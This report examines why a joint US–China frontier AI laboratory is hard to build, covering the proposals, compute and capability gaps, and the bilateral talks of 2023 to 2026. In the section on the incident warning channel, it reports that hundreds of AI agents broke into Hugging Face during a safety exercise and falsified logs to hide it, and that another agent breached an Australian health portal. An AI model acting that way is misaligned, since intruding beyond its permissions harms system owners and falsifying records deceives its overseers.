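# Why an AI research institution that includes both the United States and China is hard to build

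## What is a joint US–China frontier AI institution, and why would both countries have to be in it?

A joint US–China frontier AI institution would be an organisation in which several governments, including those of the United States and China, build or study the most advanced AI systems together. Nobody has founded one, but researchers and policy writers have proposed designs since at least 2023, mostly because they fear that a race between the two countries will lead them to neglect safety, or because they fear what a single government or company could do if it alone had the strongest systems. The usual models are CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, and ITER, the multinational fusion project in France.

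*Frontier models* are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached so far. Developers train them by using thousands of specialised chips to process a huge body of data and adjust billions of numbers, called *model weights*, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, which is why much of the argument is about who may hold the weights. The chips and the computing time on them are called *compute*. Training needs a great deal of compute at once, while running a finished model (*inference*) needs compute in proportion to its use. Frontier models are also a *dual-use technology*, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Governments put such technologies under *export controls*, laws that forbid sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad without a licence. Many of the proposals aim at *artificial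 general intelligence* (AGI), which has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that can do most or all of the work that people do.

### Three kinds of laboratory

Institutions with similar names can involve quite different work and commitments. In a *safety laboratory*, staff from several countries test models that companies have already built and study how they work. A *model-building laboratory* trains its own frontier models and lets its members use them. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes creating one by merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one. A *monopoly laboratory* also trains frontier models, but its members forbid everyone else to do so.

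Much of the debate goes back to Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The eleven authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, listed eight jobs that an international body might do, from safety research to the control of chips, and bundled them into four imaginary institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would have experts weigh the evidence and publish reports, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
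- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance. The authors compare it to the International Civil Aviation Organization and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build leading models and spread access to them.
- An AI Safety Project would give top researchers the compute, the engineers and the access to models that they need for safety work on a large scale.

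The commission and the governance organisation are not laboratories, and bodies of their general type already existed. Ho and colleagues name the OECD, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union, among others. Members of such bodies exchange opinions, experts and drafts. Some might also accept *verification*, which means checking, without relying on a party's word, that it keeps an agreement. Even then, inspectors would take away only a finding about a model, whereas laboratory staff need the model itself, or at least remote access to it.

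The paper raises doubts about all four. A commission could become politicised, and there was little research on the risks of advanced AI for it to summarise, whereas the IPCC assessment that the paper cites drew on 14,000 papers. Standards take years to negotiate, but models change in months. States might also stay out of a strict regime because they expect others to cheat or fear that inspectors will steal secrets.

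Ho and colleagues' concerns about the two laboratories bear more directly on a US–China institution. Companies might refuse to give the Safety Project access to their models, because a visiting researcher could copy the weights, work out how the developer trained the model, or train a second model on the first one's outputs to copy its abilities (*distillation*). The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies that develop the dangerous systems. The Collaborative faces a dual-use problem. A system strong enough to defend its members against dangerous AI would also do exceptional harm if misused, and it becomes harder to contain as more countries have it. Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, but the United States and China are military rivals, and each could see the other as such a state.

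They also made a grid showing which goals each job might serve. For managing geopolitical risk, safety research gets a "no", joint development of frontier AI gets a "maybe", and only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips get a "yes". If that is right, the least demanding kind of laboratory, one that does only safety research, would do nothing about the rivalry between the two countries, however useful its research.

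*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) describes a monopoly laboratory, the only place in the world allowed to train AI above a set amount of computing power. States that sign the treaty would order cloud-computing companies, which almost all AI developers use, to block larger training runs. Hausenloy et al. think this would need no new domestic surveillance, because those companies already track the size of the runs on their machines. Later, members would track the chips themselves through a directory and deny chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that stay out or break the rules.

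The consortium would start with models about as strong as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Staff would look for new designs that match GPT-4 and that they can prove are safe, and would move on to stronger models only after finding them. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The site would be on neutral ground, with no connection to the internet. Its scientists would do compartmentalized work, undergo background checks and face prison for leaks.

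Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a limit on compute works only while compute remains a good proxy for capability. As methods improve, smaller training runs reach the same capability, so the limit has to keep coming down. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later, and the ban would have to cover many more people. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly leave aside whether MAGIC and the ban are politically feasible. They imagine national bans first, in the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development, followed by a treaty.

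### What members would have to pool

Any of these laboratories needs chips, model weights, training methods, data, staff and a way to make decisions. The members' choice of laboratory strongly affects how much of each they must give up.

A safety laboratory needs a lot of chips by university standards, but companies have already paid to train the models it studies. A model-building laboratory has to keep up with the largest company, because a member that can find better models elsewhere has little reason to stay. The cost of keeping up is very uncertain. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects $6.6 billion for the leading training run of 2028 and $20.6 billion for the leading cluster of chips. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, puts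 the cost of the largest run at a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. The two estimates for a training run differ by a factor of about 150, which two years or so of growth cannot easily explain, so a finance ministry would have to sign up without knowing the cost. Members of a monopoly laboratory would supply its chips and also give up the right to use their remaining chips for frontier training.

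Much safety research doesn't require access to a model's weights. Researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities, or try to break its safeguards, by sending it questions and reading its answers through an interface. Other work, such as tracing what happens inside the model, does require the weights, though Ho and colleagues note that an older, less sensitive model may be enough. A joint laboratory that builds models can't use these compromises, because the weights are its product. Its members must either each take a copy or agree on who keeps the only one. If the laboratory had a monopoly on frontier models, a member that lost access to the weights would have no frontier model of its own.

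Training methods are harder to keep secret because staff carry them in their heads. Staff of a safety laboratory might pick some up by accident, but American and Chinese engineers who train a model together have to use them openly. Goldstein and Salib count this flow of ideas as a benefit. Data looks easiest to share. Most training data is public, according to Abecassis and colleagues; the expensive part is the labelling and annotation that companies pay experts to do. Members could split that cost or ask companies to license the data they already have.

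Staffing is also harder for a model-building laboratory than for a safety laboratory. Ho and colleagues propose dual appointments for a safety laboratory, so that researchers can keep posts at companies, but a model-building laboratory needs many of the best engineers from both countries full time. US law complicates this even when nobody travels, because giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it (a *deemed export*). Sharing it with a Chinese colleague in a California office can therefore raise the same legal questions as sending it to China. MAGIC would also monitor its scientists' private lives and ban them from joining similar projects after they leave.

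A safety laboratory decides what to study and what to publish. Governments that build a model together must also decide when to train the next one, when to release it, and how much compute each side gets to run it. The directors of a monopoly laboratory would decide for every signatory country whether frontier AI advances at all.

So the demands on members grow from the safety laboratory to the monopoly, except for openness among the members. Hausenloy and colleagues want their consortium, MAGIC, to vet research before it reaches even the signatory states, and they expect countries to join for the economic benefits and greater safety without seeing the internal work. A member of MAGIC would therefore give up more than a member of a model-building laboratory and might learn less. It would also depend far more on the other members' honesty, because a *secret parallel project*, meaning a national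 AI programme that a member runs covertly beside the joint one, would defeat a monopoly but hardly disturb a safety laboratory.

### Where the frontier is

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, reported on 27 October 2026 that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large chip clusters put the shares at roughly 75% and 15%. The older figures compare the performance of clusters, while the newer ones follow chips through customs records, so the drop from 15% to 10% is not evidence that China has lost ground.

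Smuggling makes China's share of the world's AI compute uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about two million H100-equivalents. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI (2026), puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China would have about 12%, or about 17% if the highest smuggling estimate is right. These are rough calculations from sources with different methods, but the results are close to the customs figure, and both put China clearly behind the United States. Chinese chip production will not change that order soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity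 of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The distance in capability is much shorter. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and on that index every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models behind by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four months to 14, in data that end in December 2025. Later readings disagree about the direction:

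- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier, and found that the gap was widening. The Decoder, a news site, adds that the centre probably has a political agenda and that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap.
- Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of Congress in April 2026 that the best Chinese models lag by several months or more.
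- According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in April.

The 2.7% difference in score may be consistent with a long delay, because models released many months apart can have similar scores. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, about 6% below Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It also scored below OpenAI's o3, a model more than seven months older, although the margins of error overlap. Most of this evidence fits a lag of somewhat more than half a year, and none of it is more recent than the spring of 2026.

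An institution without the United States would thus lack nearly three quarters of the compute and every model that has led the field since 2023. China has a tenth of the compute and the second-best models, so the case for including it is less obvious. It rests mostly on what would happen if the members found a danger and stopped training. If they stopped for longer than the Chinese lag, developers outside the institution would take the lead, and the most advanced work would go on under no joint control. Forethought sees great value in being able to halt development for as little as a few months, and a seven-month lead would be just about long enough for that, but not for MAGIC's rule of stopping until somebody can prove that the next step is safe.

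Much of the Chinese work would not stay in China either. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released many of their strongest models with open weights, which anyone can download. China's absence would matter less for a safety laboratory. The laboratory's findings would still be true, but Chinese developers would have less reason to act on them, which is why Ho and colleagues want broad membership in the long run.

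An institution that included both countries would leave out little of the world's frontier AI development. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models and current to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all estimated compute in frontier training. The database covers a selection of models and does not measure everything a country spends, so it may miss smaller efforts. Beijing may not want what such an institution would offer, however. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI in factories, hospitals and public services. If he is right, a laboratory with a mandate to build AGI would be pursuing a goal held more by American companies than by the Chinese state.

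An institution would also have to include those companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The leading models also belong to private developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A government that signs a founding treaty contributes its legal authority and money, but to contribute chips, model weights and engineers, it has to hire the companies, buy them out or compel them.

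### The main proposals

| Proposal | Year | Task | Place of China | Place of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | 2023 | Safety research on existing models | Not named; US and UK likely to lead, broad membership later | Grant access to models by agreement |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | 2023 | Buy or build frontier models and spread access | Not named | Partners and contractors |
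| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | 2023 | Only laboratory allowed to build advanced AI | Possible champion, with the US | Must stop their own frontier training |
| Joint laboratory (Goldstein and Salib) | 2025 | Build the world's best models | Equal partner of the US | One leading developer from each country merges |
| Bridge-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | 2025 | Build frontier models for mid-sized economies | Outside, like the US | May share data under licence |
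| "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) | 2026 | Build AGI; members ban other frontier training | Invited, but not as a founder | Build under contract; may buy shares, no votes |

The two proposals with the most practical detail both leave China out as a founder, but for different reasons. Forethought supplies a draft treaty with shares, voting thresholds and a rule for where the data centres go. It proposes an *allied project*, a joint project of the United States and friendly states, and leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes Washington would refuse anything else. Abecassis and colleagues cover costs, planned computing sites and the supply of researchers. Their bridge-power plan is meant to free its members from dependence on either the United States or China, so it excludes both.

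These six designs, from five publications, are a small sample. Others include the "CERN for AI" proposed by Miles Brundage, who also co-wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues. Of the six, Goldstein and Salib's design comes closest to terms that Washington and Beijing could sign as equals. It has a common base model, a separate version of it for each country and a roughly even split of the compute to run those versions. Goldstein and Salib do not say how the two governments would vote.

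## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI so far, and where did they stop?

Official talks between the United States and China have dealt with much smaller matters than any of these designs. Between 2023 and 2026, the two governments went from signing general statements about risk to setting up a dialogue and a channel for warnings. A joint laboratory would need much of what one or the other refused, such as a common governing body and access to models or chips.

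### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. They acknowledged that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm, and they agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They did not create an institution or give anyone access to a model.

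On the second day, the British hosts discussed access with a smaller group of governments they regarded as like-minded. Ten countries, the EU and several leading companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before release. The group included the United States but not China.

In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of national AI safety institutes, which governments set up to test models and study their risks. The network had members from nine countries and the EU, but China is not a member. Of all the official bodies, this network does the work most like that of a safety laboratory. Chinese research institutions formed their own association in February 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes.

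Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to direct talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes the lack of progress to a mismatch between the delegations. Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while Beijing sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. One possible trade was "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, notes that this idea was rejected in 2024 and thinks it should be rejected again.

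A Chinese official might well describe the Geneva talks differently. If American chip controls are the main limit on what Chinese developers can train, talks about AI that exclude those controls omit an important issue. Negotiators could keep chips off the agenda in Geneva because the subject was risk. They could hardly do so in talks about a joint laboratory, which would need chips to operate.

A narrower agreement followed in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was already US policy under the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so only China's agreement was new. Neither side had to disclose anything or accept any checks. The statement also left open how far AI may be used in early warning or strike planning, where an AI error could still influence the human decision.

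At the United Nations, too, the two governments were still supporting each other's resolutions in 2024. In March, China co-sponsored an American General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Neither resolution is binding.

### Competing plans, 2025

At the next large summit, in Paris in February 2025, China and about sixty others signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined. In his speech there, Vice President JD Vance warned against heavy regulation and against partnerships with authoritarian governments.

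The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July, called for exporting American chips, models and software to allies and for countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that deal with AI. On 26 July Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China wanted to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which he presented as a way to keep AI from becoming exclusive to a few countries and companies. American membership in Li's organisation would have conflicted with the Action Plan's call to counter Chinese influence in such bodies.

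The United Nations was the obvious alternative venue. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI. He preferred cooperation between sovereign states to management by an international bureaucracy.

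That position is incompatible with a monopoly laboratory such as MAGIC. It is more compatible with a deal that two governments make directly and can leave when they like. The 2026 talks took that form.

### Beijing in May and Shanghai in July 2026

AI was on the agenda when Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in mid-May 2026. Writing on the eve of the meeting, Singer argued that the chances of agreement were better than in 2024 because both countries now had reason to fear the same models. Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to catch up soon. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of large-scale AI attacks on American banks. In China, the Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

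Singer wanted the leaders to start by discussing how to test models. The two sides could compare how they organise *red teams*, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix it. He did not want them to share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or the specialised biological knowledge that some tests require. Singer supported cooperation, but his proposal stopped well short of joint work on a model. Whatever Trump and Xi said to each other about AI, their officials did not hold a first session on it until September.

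Meanwhile, China founded its organisation. Representatives of 29 countries, not including the United States, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia (Caixin Global, 2026). The organisation is based in Shanghai and is not part of the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

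Its functions are broad. Members are to promote international cooperation on AI and its governance, and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". The concrete offers around the launch came from Xi, who promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with regional blocs such as the African Union and ASEAN, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. These programmes are meant to spread AI to countries that have little of it. Hun Manet, the prime minister of Cambodia, called for wider access to advanced models and computing power, which is closer to the Frontier AI Collaborative of Ho and colleagues. Neither the published aims nor Xi's offers include jointly training a frontier model.

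An intergovernmental organisation for AI now exists, with a founding treaty, a headquarters and China as a member. In principle, its members could later give it a laboratory. But the United States would have to join a body that its rival designed and hosts, and none of the founding members that Caixin Global lists develops frontier models.

### The agent incidents and the warning channel

In the same month, nearly 700 AI *agents* built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and data, during what should have been a safety exercise. Agents are systems that pursue a task over many steps on their own, using software tools and often the internet. The agents also falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster,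 cites both cases as examples of the risk that led Washington and Beijing to set up a channel for warnings.

The connection is plausible, but it is the reporter's and the analysts' interpretation, and officials gave no cause in their announcements. Interest in talks also predated the incidents, since Singer and Bessent were worried about AI-driven cyberattacks by May. The incidents better explain the choice of a warning channel. If an agent that nobody ordered to attack turns up inside a foreign hospital or ministry, the victim may mistake it for an attack by the other state. A prompt call from the government of the country the agent came from could prevent that mistake. The Australian case is close to this situation, but it involved allies.

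Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that before such a call could be made, each government would need a domestic rule requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. They would probably also need technical staff for the job, either at the existing safety institutes or at new regulators.

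The threshold is hard to set. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the Australian one, had it happened in China, would have met Triolo's test but might not have met Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, adds that some incidents will be deliberate attacks, and a government that ordered one is unlikely to report it.

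Secrecy is also a concern when the two sides only exchange messages, because a useful warning would have to describe what the agents did, and a rival can learn from that what the models are capable of. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

### What the September texts contain

Trump received Xi in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Just before the visit, the two countries' trade negotiators held what a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent concentrated on the warning channel at those preparatory meetings, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House announced the outcome late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances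 a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese State Council published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
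| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | Bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The American and Chinese versions are the same in substance, and the most visible difference is the name. Trump dislikes the word "artificial," so his administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to the White House, the two sides agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government kept "AI" throughout, and so did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The agreement is about AI in general, not superintelligence in the older sense of a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The different names could still cause trouble if the two sides disagreed about whether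 the channel covers an ordinary program.

Both texts leave out the more important details. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that there was still no public information on who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. With no announced staff or alert threshold, the channel still falls short of the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, to which some commentators have compared it.

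Lack of time may explain part of the vagueness. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said the schedule had been very tight and that the two countries meant to take up specific questions in November. The remarks appear in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US–China AI dialogue in November discuss?"), by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The piece lists possible topics, including a common definition of "major risk" and rules on which incidents to report, how fast and with what information. It also calls for consequences if a side fails to report, and suggests bringing more countries into the discussion. Washington would probably resist that last idea, judging by its record at the UN.

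Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads it for China, according to the Taiwanese United Daily News group's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue begins"). The arrangement is unusual because both men also run the trade negotiations. AI is therefore discussed in a channel that meets often and has the leaders' attention, but alongside tariffs and chips, which got in the way in Geneva. A quarrel about trade could easily interrupt the talks on safety.

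### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted the dialogue to protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. He also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), another article on ChinaTechNews.com. Testing had not appeared in the September texts. Singer had recommended the subject in May, and it overlaps more with the work of a safety laboratory than anything else on the official agenda. But an exchange of practices is much less than a laboratory, because each government would explain how it tests its own country's models without letting the other's researchers test them.

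Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Trump told the forum that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. He also called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to watch. Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but that the account describes no agreed safety mechanism.

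The most substantial result, if it holds, concerns the armed forces. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives two versions of the commitment from that interview. One is that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing its target. The other is that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A general could satisfy this version by approving a campaign and leaving the rest to machines, so it would hardly restrict what either army is likely to want to do.

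It isn't clear which version Xi accepted, or whether he accepted either in those words. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry reported only the general wish to keep AI under human control and named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide over life and death"), which also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

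The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima agreement but a weaker commitment. In Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on one kind of decision, and both governments confirmed it. The Shenzhen understanding might cover most of modern warfare, but what is known of it comes mainly from an interview with an American cabinet member.

Trump went further on 20 November, telling reporters at the White House that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details about what the guardrails would be, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. It adds that Trump was under pressure at home over a growing number of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White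 House's cyber director. This pressure may have influenced his change of tone as much as anything Xi said.

Washington had tightened its chip restrictions again that week, on 16 November. On the day of the summit, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that Beijing firmly opposed a series of recent American measures, but that the two trade teams remained in contact at all levels, as Global Times reports in *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*.

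### The November round

The next session of the dialogue was due in November, and UDN reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. No other outlet seems to have given that date. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US–China AI dialogue: what should come next"), an opinion piece published by Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still treated the session as upcoming and proposed that it turn to what developers must do before they release a system. As of 3 December, there appears to have been no public report that the session took place or that either government had called it off.

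Expectations had been modest. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim was only to start discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. In the same article, Sisson expected no breakthrough but thought that even a small agreement could lead to more.

A parallel negotiation between the two armed forces gives some idea of the pace. In September the Chinese government disclosed that the two sides were working on a memorandum about preventing accidents involving ships and aircraft, a subject on which their officers have met for years. It was still unfinished in November, and progress had been slow because officials in the US administration disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A lack of summits does not explain the delay, since in early December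 Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year. Rules for AI incidents will probably take longer than this memorandum because the two sides have yet to define an incident.

### Has any government proposed a joint laboratory?

Neither the AI passages of the September announcements nor the published accounts of Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting contain a proposal for a laboratory where the United States and China would build or study frontier models together. The governments at Bletchley came closest when they promised to support a network of safety research, but the network they later built consists of separate institutes and excludes China. When European leaders speak of a "CERN for AI", they mostly mean a European facility. A smaller state may have proposed a plan that includes both powers, or an official may have raised one privately, but Washington and Beijing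 have not mentioned one in their announcements.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. The two sides have since moved from a single failed meeting in Geneva to a standing dialogue with testing on its agenda, which is some evidence against his view. But they have agreed only to talk and to warn each other, and neither commitment requires one country to depend on the other. They have not agreed to pool any chips, model weights, data, staff or money.

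## Why might a government refuse a joint project that it believes would be safer?

A government may refuse a joint project that it believes would make disaster less likely, because joining would also mean giving up its chance of winning alone. The talks between Washington and Beijing have not forced either government to make that choice because, unlike a shared laboratory, a dialogue and a warning channel do not change the American lead.

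### The argument for a joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, make the case for such a laboratory in their April 2025 essay. It comes down to seven steps:

1. Advanced AI may give its first owner an unassailable military advantage, so the loser of a race risks annihilation if war breaks out.
2. The race is dangerous even before anyone wins it, because a country that falls behind has a reason to attack while it still can.
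3. Both countries would therefore be better off getting such systems at the same time, which would preserve today's balance of power.
4. Disarmament won't achieve this. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools, but a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up the science, medicine and wealth that come with it.
5. Sharing a model is nearly free, because its owner can copy it without losing it. The leader could let the other side catch up at once.
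6. A mere promise to share is not credible, since either country could build a better model in secret and hand over a worse one.
7. If the two countries jointly run the best laboratory in the world, each knows that it has access to the best model.

They also expect the laboratory to be more careful. When two countries race, each worries that caution will make it lose the lead, so both spend less on keeping control of their systems.

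The fifth step is true of copying a model but not of running it. A country with one ten-thousandth of its rival's compute could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies. For this reason, Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to split inference compute roughly equally. On Epoch AI's figures, equalizing the two countries' total AI compute would require the United States to give up more than two fifths of its own. It would give up less if the split covered only the joint model, but this would probably still be Washington's largest concession under the plan.

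An American official is most likely to reject the third step, for a reason Goldstein and Salib give in an earlier essay. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) describes a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while his opponent starts ten miles away, may be right to run. If both are at the starting line and can agree to call off the race, they should. The essay also considers races with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the last, for instance because better AI speeds up work on the next model. There, too, the side already ahead has the most reason to keep going.

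So the argument is strongest when the two countries are close to level. Goldstein and Salib wrote soon after DeepSeek's r1 model alarmed Washington, and even then they doubted that China had caught up. An American president with a lead of half a year or more and most of the chips could accept their reasoning about footraces and conclude that the United States should compete.

### The case for racing

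American officials usually describe AI as a contest with one winner. The administration titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay on QOSHE, summarises the plan's premise that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. In May 2026, Bessent called keeping the lead "of utmost importance". *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he also said the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. On that view, a joint laboratory would give away the lead that makes China willing to negotiate.

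He has kept to this position. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the superhero and China the supervillain of the contest, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The Straits Times reported that after the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent described American laboratories' lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with the competition.

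Democrats have used similar language. A Lawfare article quotes Senator Chuck Schumer warning that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere, alongside Republican Senator Ted Cruz's call to "outrace" China in innovation. In May 2026, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that there was almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw a winner-takes-all race (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Formal talks began a few months later, so the attitude is less rigid than it sounded.

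Company leaders helped to spread the idea. On the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full page in The Washington Post to tell the president that America must win "the AI War". In an earlier essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen had called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites both and argues that the story benefits the people who tell it. The story could still be true, but the companies are unreliable sources on how dangerous the race is, because a government that believes the story will regulate them less.

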